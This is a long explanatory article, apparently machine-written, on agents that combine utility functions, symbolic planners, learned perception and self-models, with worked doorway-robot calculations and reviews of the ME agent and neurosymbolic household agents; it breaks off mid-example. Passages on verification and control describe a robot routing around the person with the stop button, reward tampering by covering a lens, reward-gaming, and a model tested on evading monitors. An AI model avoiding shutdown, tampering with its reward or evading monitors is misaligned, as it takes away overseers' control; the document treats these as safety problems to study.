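# Self-aware utility-maximising agents with symbolic planners and learned perception: designs and safety questions

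## The four parts of the design and the questions they raise

An artificial agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that gets information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. One family of designs divides this work among four parts. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the designers want the agent to prefer. A symbolic planner searches for sequences of actions, using explicit statements of what each action requires and changes. Learned perception is a neural network, trained on data, that turns camera images or other sensor readings into labels, estimates or symbols. The self-model is the agent's information about its own state, abilities, knowledge, goals or future behaviour.

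In the engineering sense, an agent is self-aware if it has a self-model and uses it to make decisions. This functional definition implies nothing about consciousness. A robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its battery charge and returns to its dock before it runs out would qualify in a small way. Researchers have built many systems with two or three of the four parts, but no well-documented system has all four in full.

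Most planning languages in use today descend from the one that *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) introduced for a program that searches for a sequence of operators leading from a starting description of the world to one in which a stated goal is provably true. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) recounts that by the late 1980s researchers had found purely symbolic agents fragile and slow, because real surroundings changed faster than the agents could replan. Botti expects the best agents to mix techniques, for example by using a neural network to interpret a situation and a symbolic planner to choose the actions. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a recent architecture of this general kind, with explicit planning, reasoning about norms, and a module that monitors operating conditions and sets goals for the agent's own upkeep.

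The leading AI systems of 2026 plan inside large neural networks, and people who want to follow a plan rely heavily on the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that this written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the model's predecessor, and concludes that auditing needs methods beyond reading it. The evidence for the decline comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Explicit planners attract interest because they store their plans, and the conditions that allow each step, as data that a person or another program can read.

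### The loop and the planner

The agent runs in a loop. It reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, searches for plans, carries out an action from the best plan, and compares the result with its prediction. This comparison matters more as the agent's knowledge grows, because a mismatch is evidence of an error in what the agent has recorded about the world or about itself.

Its knowledge of the world sits in a world model, a representation of how the world is and how actions change it. For a symbolic planner this consists largely of action descriptions. A delivery robot standing in a corridor might have this one:

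```
enter(doorway)
  preconditions:  at(corridor), clear(doorway)
  adds:           at(room)
  deletes:        at(corridor)
```

*A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2024) describes how PDDL, the standard planning language, represents actions. Each action has preconditions, effects that make facts true and effects that make facts false. For example, a robot can enter a room only if it is in the corridor and the doorway is clear. After it enters, it is in the room and no longer in the corridor. The planner looks for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end.

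Searching for a plan takes a lot of computation. Even when every action has one certain result and the starting point is fixed, planning is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves every large problem in this class quickly. Planners therefore rely on heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. A popular kind ignores the "deletes" line, so the robot would count as being in the corridor and the room at once. The simplified problem is unrealistic, but its solution takes little computation to find and steers the search in a sensible direction.

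A world model can also be a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Núñez-Molina and colleagues note that people can usually interpret symbolic models but usually cannot interpret neural ones. Anyone who reads the symbolic description of `enter` can see that its writer forgot to require a charged battery, but finding the same omission in a network's several million weights would take research.

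The readable version has no connection to actual doorways, and the symbol `clear(doorway)` has no meaning for the planner beyond its place in the rules. Grounding is the link between such a symbol and the thing in the world it is meant to stand for. In this family of designs, a neural network supplies that link, and it makes mistakes. A classical planner treats each precondition as true or false, so it has to treat the network's label as correct. The partially observable Markov decision process is a more realistic mathematical setting, in which the true state is hidden and the agent has to infer it from observations. Methods for it exist, but combining it with symbols is hard. When Núñez-Molina and colleagues looked for ways to learn symbolic action descriptions where actions have uncertain results and the state is partly hidden, they found only one preliminary attempt.

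### Expected utility at a doorway

A utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action or plan with the highest expected utility by its own estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P<sub>A</sub>(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P<sub>A</sub>(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. The result is an average of the utilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

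Suppose the delivery robot's camera network reports that the doorway is clear. The robot gives any doorway a 0.9 chance of being clear, based on past experience. The network reports "clear" with probability 0.95 when the doorway is clear and 0.10 when it is blocked. Entering is worth +10 if the doorway is clear and −200 if it is blocked, since the robot would hit something. A detour is worth +6 either way.

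If the robot takes the label as fact, entering is worth 10 and the detour has no chance. If it treats the label as evidence, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the doorway really is clear:

P(clear | "clear") = (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 0.855 / 0.865 ≈ 0.9884

EU(enter) ≈ 0.9884 × 10 − 0.0116 × 200 ≈ 7.6

That still beats 6, so the robot enters. Now let its self-model contain one more fact, that the lens is dirty, and let dirt raise the chance of a false "clear" from 0.10 to 0.40:

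P(clear | "clear") = 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.1 × 0.40) = 0.855 / 0.895 ≈ 0.9553

EU(enter) ≈ 0.9553 × 10 − 0.0447 × 200 ≈ 0.6

The robot takes the detour. The doorway, the label and the utilities are the same as before, and the only new information is about the robot. Because a collision has such low utility, a small change in the chance of a blockage can change the decision. Entering is better than the detour only while that chance is below about 1.9 per cent, and the dirty lens raises the robot's estimate from 1.2 to 4.5 per cent.

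The utilities need as much scrutiny as the probabilities, because a designer can rank the outcomes correctly and still get the wrong choice. In the encyclopedia's umbrella example, two utility functions rank the outcomes identically but lead to opposite choices about carrying the umbrella. In the doorway example, changing the collision's utility from −200 to −50 preserves the ranking (a clear passage, then the detour, then the crash), but it raises the expected utility of entering with a dirty lens to about 7.3, so the robot drives in.

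Philosophers dispute whether maximising expected utility is the right rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Engineers meet imprecise probabilities first, because nobody knows that a dirty lens produces false "clear" reports at a rate of exactly 0.40. Sometimes this does no harm. The robot switches to the detour when the rate passes roughly 0.17, so any estimate well above that leads to the same choice. But if the engineers can say only that the rate lies between 0.10 and 0.40, the formula gives no single answer, and they need a further rule.

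### Four kinds of self-model

The dirty lens and the robot's width belong to a model of the agent's body and abilities. So does the description of `enter`, because it is a claim about what this particular robot can do. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) gives an initial design for an agent whose self-model contains such descriptions, listing the preconditions and results of every action the agent has. When a part wears out and an action stops working as described, the agent detects the failure, uses machine learning to correct the description, and makes new plans. A verification step then checks these plans against the system's safety properties.

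An agent may also model its own knowledge and ignorance; the planning agent ME is an early example. Such an agent can represent that it does not know whether the doorway is clear, and can therefore plan to find out. Suppose the robot with the dirty lens can wipe it and look again, and the errors of the two looks are independent. If the robot enters on a second "clear" and takes the detour otherwise, its expected utility is about 8.7, compared with 6 for taking the detour at once. Wiping the lens is therefore worth doing if it reduces utility by less than about 2.7. A robot that could represent only the doorway, and not its own information about the doorway, would have no reason to consider wiping the lens.

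Another self-model represents the agent's goals and reasons. *Synergizing Domain Expertise with Self-Awareness in Software Systems* (2020) calls part of this goal-awareness, meaning knowledge of current goals, objectives, preferences and constraints, for instance in the form of a utility function. Belief-desire-intention agents have goal-awareness because they store their goals and commitments as explicit data. With such a model, the robot can report that it took the detour because of the lens, and a person can compare the report with the calculation. But an agent may also give a plausible reason that had no part in the decision, so the model's explanations are reliable only to the extent that it is connected to the process that chose the action.

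The last kind covers the agent's own future behaviour. In the simplest version, the robot predicts that it will take the detour on every dusty afternoon and schedules its deliveries accordingly. A stronger version predicts how the agent would act after a change to itself. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues centre their account of self-models on whether a system can predict the consequences of modifying its own goals, body or behaviour. They point out that an agent whose world model includes itself can form plans that involve modifying itself.

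A system may have one of these kinds without another. For example, a robot may store the length of its arm to the millimetre but keep no record of why it moved the arm. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise separate a model of the body from a model of one's own mind, and observe that a system may model other agents well without being able to apply that skill to itself. The 2020 guideline, which draws on the psychologist Ulric Neisser, instead lists five capabilities. The most basic, stimulus-awareness, requires only that a system have knowledge of stimuli. By that standard almost any program with a sensor has some self-awareness, so the label "self-aware" conveys very little until one knows what the self-model covers.

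### Verification, control and accuracy

What can anyone prove about such an agent? Formal verification proves mathematically, or checks exhaustively, that a system or a model of it meets a stated property. Model checking, a type of formal verification, examines every possible run of a program or its model. Engineers usually run these checks before a system goes into use, but *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes that an agent also run them during operation, on the consequences of its own choices.

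*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a verification result as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A verified agent can therefore still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. The paper's example of wrong requirements is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt.

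The doorway example illustrates the first of these. An engineer could prove that the robot never enters when its computed chance of a blockage exceeds 1.9 per cent. If the lens got dirty and the self-model still listed it as clean, the proof would still hold, but the robot would run into obstacles almost four times as often as it had calculated. Russell and colleagues mention the option of verifying only that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. This narrower claim leaves the perception network outside the proof. They add that the statistical guarantees available for learned components mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and even there require prohibitively large samples. Dividing the design into separate parts does help, since engineers may be able to prove things about the planner and the utility calculation and then state exactly what they are assuming about the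 network.

A separate question is whether people can stop or correct the agent once it is running. Corrigibility is the property of not resisting shutdown or correction by the people responsible for the agent. A utility maximiser does not have it automatically. Suppose halting in the corridor is worth 0 and going on is worth 7.6. If the robot's planner can find a route that avoids the person with the stop button, and taking it reduces that value only slightly, the formula ranks it above the route that passes the button. The robot needs no fear or wish to survive for this to happen. Russell and colleagues make the general point that avoiding whatever would prevent a task is a natural subgoal of almost any task. They suggest that researchers may be able to design utility functions or decision processes without this effect.

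People can also lose control of an agent through reward corruption, in which the agent raises its measured reward or utility by tampering with the sensors, people or code that produce it. For example, if the designers score the robot by the number of doorways that look clear on its camera, it would get a high score by taping a photograph of an empty doorway over the lens.

The remaining question is how accurate the self-model is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues single out the danger of a mismatch between self-model and reality. Some mismatches lose more utility than others. If the robot's lens is clean but its self-model lists it as dirty, the robot takes a needless detour and loses about 1.6 in expected utility. If the lens is dirty but listed as clean, the robot enters when it should not and loses about 5.4. The robot would need many collisions to learn the state of its lens from collisions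 alone, since it would hit something about once in 86 entries with a clean lens and about once in 22 with a dirty one. It would do better to test the lens directly, against a doorway whose state it has confirmed in some other way.

Better accuracy makes the robot safer at the doorway, but it can also make the robot harder to control. An agent with a good model of its own future can foresee that someone is about to switch it off and plan accordingly.

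## ME: a planning agent that reasons about its own knowledge

Daphne Liu and Lenhart Schubert, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, developed the agent ME (Motivated Explorer) in a series of papers from 2009 to 2015. ME acts in a small simulated world. It has three of the four parts of the design, namely a utility function, a symbolic planner and a self-model, but no learned perception. *Toward Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2015) gives the fullest account of the agent and reports the main experiments.

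*Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, an earlier paper by Schubert, defines explicit self-awareness as a self-model of human-like scope, stored in a form that general inference methods can use and that the agent can communicate. ME's self-model follows this standard, though Liu and Schubert (2009), in *Incorporating Planning and Reasoning into a Self-Motivated, Communicative Agent*, claim only that ME meets it "to some extent". ME stores facts about its location, possessions, hunger and fatigue, along with descriptions of its own actions, and it can work out which questions its stored facts leave open. A user can ask ME whether a statement is true or which things fit a description, but not why it chose an action.

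### The simulated world

The main experiments use five places joined by roads: home, school, gym, plaza and company. A character called Guru stands at the school and answers questions. There is a piano at home, a note at the company, and food and drink for sale at the plaza. ME starts at home with no money, some hunger and thirst, and no ability to cook or swim. Fire and rain start and stop at random, and a fire can interrupt what ME is doing.

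When ME arrives somewhere, the simulator adds facts about the things there to ME's beliefs. The designers hide certain kinds of fact, such as whether an item is edible or what Guru knows, and ME has to learn these by reading, asking or inferring. The simulator's facts are all true when ME receives them, so ME never has to decide how far to trust them, as the doorway robot must with labels from a camera. A user can type in more facts, but the system rejects any that conflict with the simulated world. This check requires a complete and correct record of that world. Liu (2012) warns in *Combining Self-Motivation with Planning and Inference in a Self-Motivated Cognitive Agent Framework* that ME's view may still be incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, since things can change after ME leaves.

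Nearly every action ME can take carries a reward. Working earns 10 points, swimming 12, and walking 5 minus ME's current fatigue. Eating earns four times its hunger, and sleeping four times its fatigue. Reading earns 7 points for each fact in the text that ME does not already know, so ME's utility depends directly on its self-model. Changes of state also add or subtract points. For example, ME gains 50 when the user learns the answer to a question and loses 20 for continuing to leave a question unanswered.

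ME answers people because of these numbers. A question adds to ME's beliefs that the user wants an answer, and ME then weighs answering against eating, sleeping and everything else it could do. In the interactive sessions, ME runs for one cycle each time the user enters a command, so the user can stop it by not entering the next one. None of ME's fifteen operators, the general descriptions of its possible actions, refers to that command, so ME cannot make plans about it. This is a very limited form of corrigibility because it depends on ME being unable to represent the command.

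### One cycle of planning and action

Liu and Schubert (2011), in *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, an earlier manuscript of the 2015 article, print the operator for drinking. In simplified notation it is:

```
drink(h, x)
  preconditions:  thirst(ME) = h,  h > 0,  potable(x),  has(ME, x)
  adds:           thirst(ME) = 0
  deletes:        thirst(ME) = h,  has(ME, x)
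  time:           1
  reward:         4 × h
```

The planner begins the cycle by looking for values of h and x that make every precondition match ME's beliefs. If ME has apple juice, believes it is potable and is thirsty to degree 6.5, the planner can form the action `drink(6.5, apple_juice)`, worth 26 points.

The planner then searches ahead by applying the action's effects to a copy of ME's beliefs and matching operators against the predicted state. In the main experiments it looked three actions ahead, with up to five options for the first action, four for the second and three for the third, so it compared at most 60 sequences. It adds up the rewards and passes the best total back to the current state. In one published run, ME reached the plaza thirsty and with money. Buying juice was worth 5 points and drinking it 26, so the sequence that began with the purchase was worth 31, before any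 points for changes of state, compared with 1 for walking straight home.

ME carries out only the first action of the best sequence. It then updates its beliefs with the result and whatever it can now observe, discards the rest of the plan and searches again. If a fire stops it halfway along a road, it plans from there. Each step took slightly under 0.12 seconds on the authors' computer.

ME is a utility maximiser only in a limited sense. Each of its operators predicts a single result, so the expected-utility formula reduces to a sum of rewards along one predicted future. ME's calculations leave out the 5 per cent chance that a fire will start at each time step. Liu and Schubert would like to add probabilities, among other extensions.

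Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. In tests on the four-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, the agent always found the shortest solution of 15 moves. With an eight-step search, this took about 55 seconds. The puzzle has only 81 distinct states, but the planner did not check for repeats and generated up to 9,840 states at each move.

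### What ME expects and what happens

Every action in this world has two descriptions. The model operator contains ME's expectations, and the planner uses it to look ahead. The actual operator determines what the simulator does when ME acts. The 2009 paper prints both for sleeping, where f is ME's fatigue at the start:

| | Model operator | Actual operator |
|---|---|---|
| Starts if | ME is at home, has fatigue of at least 0.5, is more tired than hungry, and there is no fire | The same, without the condition about fire |
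| Duration | 4f time steps | Until fatigue reaches 0 or there is a fire |
| Fatigue | Falls to 0 | Falls by 0.5 per time step |
| Hunger | Rises by 2 | Rises by 0.5 per time step |

The paper separates the model operator for sleep from the actual operator because a fire may wake ME early. But the two disagree even when nothing goes wrong. If ME goes to bed with a fatigue of 4, the model operator predicts 16 time steps of sleep and 2 points of extra hunger, while the actual operator gives 8 time steps and 4 points.

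Liu and Schubert's *Combining Self-Motivation with Logical Planning And Inference in a Reward-Seeking Agent* includes a log that shows an error of this kind. In a run with no fires, ME slept four times, each time expecting to sleep for 8 time steps but waking after 4. ME observed its new state correctly but never revised the operator because, unlike the agent that Stringer and colleagues designed, it cannot learn. In the 2011 manuscript's log, ME expected to sleep for 38 steps and did. Since ME cannot change its own operators, its designers must have made the correction.

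The mistake did little damage in that world because the reward for sleeping depended on fatigue, not time. With the same mistake, an agent that had to make a delivery at a fixed time would have planned badly. The mistake was also easy to find because both descriptions are short programs in nearly the same notation and anyone can compare them. A physical robot has only the model operator, so its engineers have to test the robot to find where the operator is wrong.

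### When a missing fact counts as false

No agent can store every false statement about its world, so many planners use a closed-world assumption, which treats any statement they have not stored and cannot infer as false. The 2009 version of ME did this, and Liu and Schubert called it excessively "skeptical". An agent with no record of any food would conclude that there was none, when it should look for some.

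Their next paper replaced this with a restricted closed-world assumption. Given a simple statement, such as "the juice is potable", ME now runs through these checks in order:

1. If the statement is among its beliefs, the answer is true.
2. If the negation is among its beliefs, the answer is false.
3. If the statement is about roads and routes, the answer is false.
4. If the subject is ME, the answer is false.
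5. If the statement is of a kind ME can observe, and its subject is somewhere ME is or has been, the answer is false.
6. Otherwise the answer is unknown.

In the sample dialogues, ME replies that it does not know whether apple juice is tasty. It denies that Guru can dance, because it has visited Guru and the designers did not hide dancing ability. It also denies that it can dance itself, because it has no stored fact that it can.

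A second procedure handles statements about knowledge. To decide whether it knows whether the juice is potable, ME evaluates "the juice is potable" with the checks above. A result of true or false means that ME knows, and a result of unknown means that it doesn't. The designers therefore don't have to list what ME doesn't know.

This introspection affects when ME can ask Guru a question, since ME must not know the answer and must believe that Guru does. In the 2011 manuscript's sample run, ME read the note at the company and learned that Guru knew whether the juice was potable. It walked to the school and asked, and much later it bought the juice and drank it. Under a full closed-world assumption, the same procedure would have classed "the juice is potable" as false, so ME would have concluded that it already knew the answer and would have had no reason to ask.

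The weakness is in the fourth check, which assumes that ME's record of positive facts about itself is complete. If a fact about ME is missing, ME believes the opposite, and the introspection procedure concludes that ME knows whether the fact is true. If the doorway robot used this rule and had no record that its lens was dirty, it would conclude that the lens was clean and that it knew this, so it would have no reason to wipe or test it. ME can recognise that it doesn't know something about juice and go to Guru, but it always has a belief, right or wrong, about the facts covered by the fourth check. The fifth check has a milder version of the same risk. If Guru learned to dance after ME left the school, ME would continue to believe until it returned that Guru couldn't dance.

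The published descriptions of ME agree on how it reasons about its own knowledge, but they do not quite match on other agents' knowledge. When asked whether Guru knows whether ME likes pasta, ME replies that it does not know, but the procedure printed in Liu and Schubert's 2011 manuscript would return false. The procedure would also return false for whether Guru knows his own tastes if ME did not know them, although the text and the dialogues assume that Guru knows such things about himself. An engineer who wanted to verify ME's introspection would first have to find out which version the program follows.

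### What the experiments isolate

Liu and Schubert compared three versions of ME in the five-place world and scored them all with the same rewards. The intact agent, with its three-step search, averaged 1,260.85 points over 10 runs of 40 actions each, with a range from 1,204.5 to 1,389.0. A random agent, which picked at random among the actions whose preconditions held, averaged −627.65 over 10 runs of the same length, with a range from −1,465 to −56. The single-goal agent searched ahead as usual, but with rewards distorted to make it pursue one meal, and averaged 193.

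The worst run of the intact agent beat the best run of the random one by more than 1,200 points, a gap far too large to be luck. The cause of the gap is less clear. The paper calls the random agent "non-self-aware" and attributes its losses to its lack of self-awareness. It argues that much of ME's self-awareness consists of anticipating its own situations and rewards, which the random agent does not do.

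But the random agent also stopped searching and taking rewards into account, and an agent that ignores the value of its actions will usually do badly, however well it models itself. And it kept some of its self-knowledge. Because it chose only among applicable actions, it still had to check that it was at home before sleeping and that it had food before eating. The experiment shows that planning for reward is better than acting at random in this world, but it does not measure how much of the benefit comes from the self-model.

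A proper control would keep the search and the rewards the same and change only what ME believes about itself. The 2009 paper considers how to do this. Deleting every fact about ME does not work, because all its operators have preconditions about ME and the agent could not act without them. The paper suggests rewriting the operators so that they no longer mention the agent, while the simulator still enforces the real conditions. ME might then try to drink juice it does not have, and fail. The paper also suggests removing only the conditions about knowledge, so that ME would eat things without first finding out whether they were edible. Neither test had been done in 2009, and the 2015 article does not report either.

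The cleanest design would compare four versions of the agent, one for each combination of lookahead or no lookahead and self-model or no self-model. The agents without lookahead should take the action with the highest immediate reward, so that utility still affects their choices, and all four should face the same fires and rain. If removing the self-model lowered the score much more with lookahead than without it, that would support the authors' view that self-knowledge matters because ME plans with it. Further runs could make the self-model increasingly wrong, for instance by having ME underestimate its fatigue by a tenth, a quarter and then a half. That would show how accurate a self-model has to be, which none of the published experiments examines.

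### A good planner with the wrong utilities

The single-goal agent's only goal was to eat pasta it had cooked itself. Liu and Schubert produced this behaviour by changing the planner's rewards. Eating, buying, cooking, working and taking cooking lessons each earned 50, and every other action earned nothing. Certain changes of state, such as gaining ingredients or becoming less hungry, also counted towards the reward, but growing tired did not. Liu and Schubert describe the agent as "deluded" because it acts as if its goal were worth far more than it is.

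The planner itself worked well. ME took five cooking lessons, earned money, bought ingredients, went home, cooked and ate, with few missteps. But it never slept in the published run, and it finished with a fatigue of about 22. Going to bed at that point would have earned 88 points under the true rewards. Someone who checked only whether ME's actions followed from its beliefs and utilities would have found nothing wrong.

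The size of the loss is harder to judge than the totals suggest, because the single-goal runs ended with the meal. The published one lasted 14 actions, against 40 for the intact agent. The two earlier papers contain similar comparisons with different goals:

| Goal of the single-goal agent | Intact agent | Single-goal agent | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza (2009 paper) | 80.5 in 18 steps | 66.5 in 18 steps | 4.5 against 3.7 |
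| Juice (the paper that followed) | 181.3 in 20 steps | 61.0 in 5 steps | 9.1 against 12.2 |
| Pasta (2015 article) | 1,260.85 in 40 steps | 193 in at least 14 steps | 31.5 against at most 13.8 |

Steps are units of simulated time in the pizza test and whole actions in the other two. Only the pizza test compares runs of equal length, with one run of each kind. The intact agent scored 14 points more in that test because it drank some juice before setting out. In the juice test, the single-goal agent had the lower total but earned more per action because it went straight for the most valuable thing available and then stopped.

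Even for the pasta, the result depends on how many actions one counts. Using only the rewards for actions in the 2011 manuscript's logs, the single-goal agent has 42 points after 13 actions and the intact agent has 28. After 14 actions, the single-goal agent has 68 and the intact agent has 104, because the intact agent's fourteenth action is a long sleep worth 76. These figures are only a partial check, because rewards for changes of state, which the manuscript does not list in full, made up 119 of the single-goal run's 187 points. A fair test would run both agents for the same length of simulated time.

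The pasta example also shows how much of ME's apparent foresight comes from its designers. Liu and Schubert explain that ME may walk to the plaza because it foresees buying ingredients, returning home, cooking and eating. That sequence takes five actions, but ME looked only three ahead in these experiments, so it could not have foreseen the meal when it left home. Instead, it followed the rewards its designers had chosen for each step on the way. In a test where such rewards were sparser, the agent took an average of 168.5 actions to find one coloured ball in a nine-by-nine grid and carry it to its place, while a specialised planner called CLG had averaged 33.7 on the same problem.

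The utilities that Liu and Schubert treat as the true ones deserve the same scrutiny, because they can reward ME for going hungry before it eats. In the world of the juice test, ME loses one point for each point of hunger it gains, then recovers that point and earns two more when it eats, for a net gain of two. The five-place world also rewards relief from hunger. In the published run, ME's hunger rose from 4 to 21 before its first meal, and cooking and eating that meal earned 231 points. Its second meal, at a hunger of 8, earned 88. A three-step search could hardly plan such a delay, and nothing suggests that ME put off eating on purpose. But a planner that looked further ahead could find that it earns more by going hungry first, much as Russell and colleagues' robot vacuum cleaner earns more by making a mess.

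## Neural networks that supply symbols to a decision-maker

ME receives true facts from its simulator, whereas a robot in a real room depends on a neural network to produce them from camera images. Researchers were testing such networks on a video game with three shapes in 2016, and on household chores in simulated homes by 2026.

### Objects from pixels

In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan combined symbols with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They objected that the symbols of classical AI got their meaning from the people who wrote them, and wanted a network to derive symbols from raw data instead.

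In their game, the agent is a plus sign that moves up, down, left or right. It earns 1 point for reaching a cross and loses 1 for reaching a circle, and the object then disappears. Some versions use the same grid of objects in every game, while others scatter the objects at random.

The network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and rebuild it, so the training images need no labels. Garnelo and colleagues trained it on 5,000 random pictures of the shapes. Its compressed layer responds strongly where there is a shape and weakly where there is only background. A program keeps the strong responses and treats each as one object. It then compares the object's pattern of responses with those of existing types, and creates a new type if none is close enough. The researchers set this threshold by hand.

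The program also has to recognise an object from one frame to the next. It scores each possible match between an old object and a new one:

L = w<sub>1</sub> × 1/(1 + d) + w<sub>2</sub> × T + w<sub>3</sub> × 1/(1 + ΔN)

Here d is the distance between the two objects, T is the learned probability that an object of the old type turns into one of the new type, and ΔN is the difference in their number of neighbours. The researchers chose the three weights by hand as well. The program then records only the relative positions of nearby pairs of objects and how these change between frames.

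### Action values without a plan

The agent chooses its moves by Q-learning. It keeps tables of action values, which estimate the total reward that will follow an action, with later rewards counting for less. There is a separate table for each pair of object types, such as plus sign and circle. After every move, the agent corrects the relevant entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

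In this rule, s is the relation between the two objects, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the new relation. The maximum is over the next actions a′, α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets how much later rewards count. To choose a move, the agent adds each action's values from all the tables that apply and takes the action with the highest sum.

Suppose a circle is immediately to the agent's right, a cross is just beyond it, and γ is 0.9. If the agent moves right, it loses 1 point for the circle and gains a discounted 0.9 for the cross one move later, for a total of −0.1. If it moves up instead, it can avoid the circle and reach the cross on its fourth move, which is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, so it takes the longer route.

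The prototype only learns action values and does not plan. Unlike ME, it never predicts sequences of future states to compare their results. Garnelo and colleagues list a planning component among their ideas for future work. Without one, an agent surrounded by circles, with every cross out of range, spends its time avoiding circles. A planner with a map of the whole screen could work out that losing one point would open the way to several crosses.

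The researchers compared the prototype with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values directly from pixels. The table gives the share of crosses among the objects each agent collected. An agent that ignored the difference between the shapes would score about 50 per cent.

| Training and test | Symbolic prototype | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | About 70% | 100% |
| Random positions | About 70% | About 50% |
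| Trained on the grid, tested on random positions | About 70% | About 50% |

DQN won on the grid because it learned to travel down a diagonal that contained only crosses. That route was useless once the objects moved, whereas the prototype's tables still applied. But the test lasted only 1,000 rounds of 100 steps, and Garnelo and colleagues accept that DQN might eventually learn the random game if trained on it. They also built into the prototype the assumptions that objects persist and that nearby objects matter most, so some of its advantage came from its designers' knowledge.

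A person can trace each of the prototype's moves to a few table entries about pairs of objects, which is much easier than explaining a move by DQN. But the prototype has almost no self-model. The plus sign is the only thing that moves in these games, so the agent never has to work out which object is its own body. Garnelo and colleagues note that a more general version would need to work this out.

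### A household agent that explores and then plans

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans how to do simulated chores, such as putting a wineglass in the dishwasher. The agent uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text.

The agent begins by exploring. At each step, an ordinary program offers the model a short list of moves, such as going to an object, opening a container or looking around. The model receives the view from the agent's position, picks a move and proposes facts, such as `on(wineglass, table)`. The program accepts a fact about where an object is only if several viewpoints support it or a physical test succeeds, such as picking the object up and putting it back. The model's prediction that milk is in the fridge can guide the search, but the program doesn't record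 this as a fact until there is evidence for it.

Exploration ends when the program has the facts it needs, when the model signals that it has finished, or when the agent runs out of steps. The result is a list of facts and a record of which object each name refers to. The agent treats the listed facts as certain and keeps no probabilities, unlike the doorway robot, which weighed the chance of a false "clear".

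A language model then writes the plan without seeing any images. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, and a program uses rules written in the planning language PDDL to block every token that could not continue a possible action. Suppose the agent stands empty-handed beside a closed dishwasher, and the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to `putin`, 0.3 to `walk` and 0.2 to `open`. Putting something in requires holding it, so the program removes `putin` and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. After each complete action, the program updates the symbolic state and works out the possible actions again.

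These constraints ensure that every action is possible, but the agent could still walk back and forth forever. It therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and explores the promising ones more. A plan that reaches the goal gets a fixed reward. Any other plan gets a negative score that depends on its length and on an estimate of how far it ends from the goal. The search also favours continuations to which the language model assigns a high probability, but less so the more often it has tried them.

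Albinhassan and colleagues tested the agent on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, two household simulators. ALFWorld requires more searching, and many of its tasks involve cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. The "direct" agents in the table look at an image and choose one action at a time. The number after each Qwen3.5 model is its size in billions of parameters.

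| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Explores, then plans (Qwen3.5, 4) | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Explores, then plans (Qwen3.5, 9) | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Explores, then plans (Qwen3.5, 27) | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct (Qwen3.5, 4) | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Direct (Qwen3.5, 27) | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct (Gemini-3-Flash) | 91.0% | 50.8% |

The smallest planning agent beat the largest direct Qwen agent by 32 points in VirtualHome and 63 in ALFWorld. It also beat Gemini-3-Flash by a wide margin in ALFWorld, but in VirtualHome the two did not differ significantly when the researchers let Gemini reason at length.

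Another experiment gave the largest Qwen model the same starting facts each time and varied only the planning method:

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan unaided | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Model reasons at length first | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Action rules only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Action rules and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, where successful plans had at most eight actions, either addition was enough. ALFWorld plans had up to 30 actions, and the agent needed both additions.

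The direct agents had a harder job because they had to work out what each action does, while the planning agent received correct rules. But the model that wrote plans unaided had a description of the actions in its instructions and still did badly in ALFWorld, so a description alone was not enough. Giving the same starting facts to an ordinary symbolic planner would help show how much the language model contributes to the planning, but the published comparisons do not include this test.

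Most of the remaining failures came from a wrong or incomplete initial state. Averaged over the three model sizes, this caused failure in 4.5 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 2.3 per cent of VirtualHome tasks, and it accounted for all the VirtualHome failures. Another 1.0 per cent of ALFWorld tasks failed later. Typically the model overlooked something small, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop, or the agent ran out of steps before it found the object.

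### A steel cup in the microwave

If the agent misses the fork, it has no usable plan and the chore stays undone. A wrong fact can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose a kitchen robot has to heat a drink, and its planner has this action:

```
heat(x)
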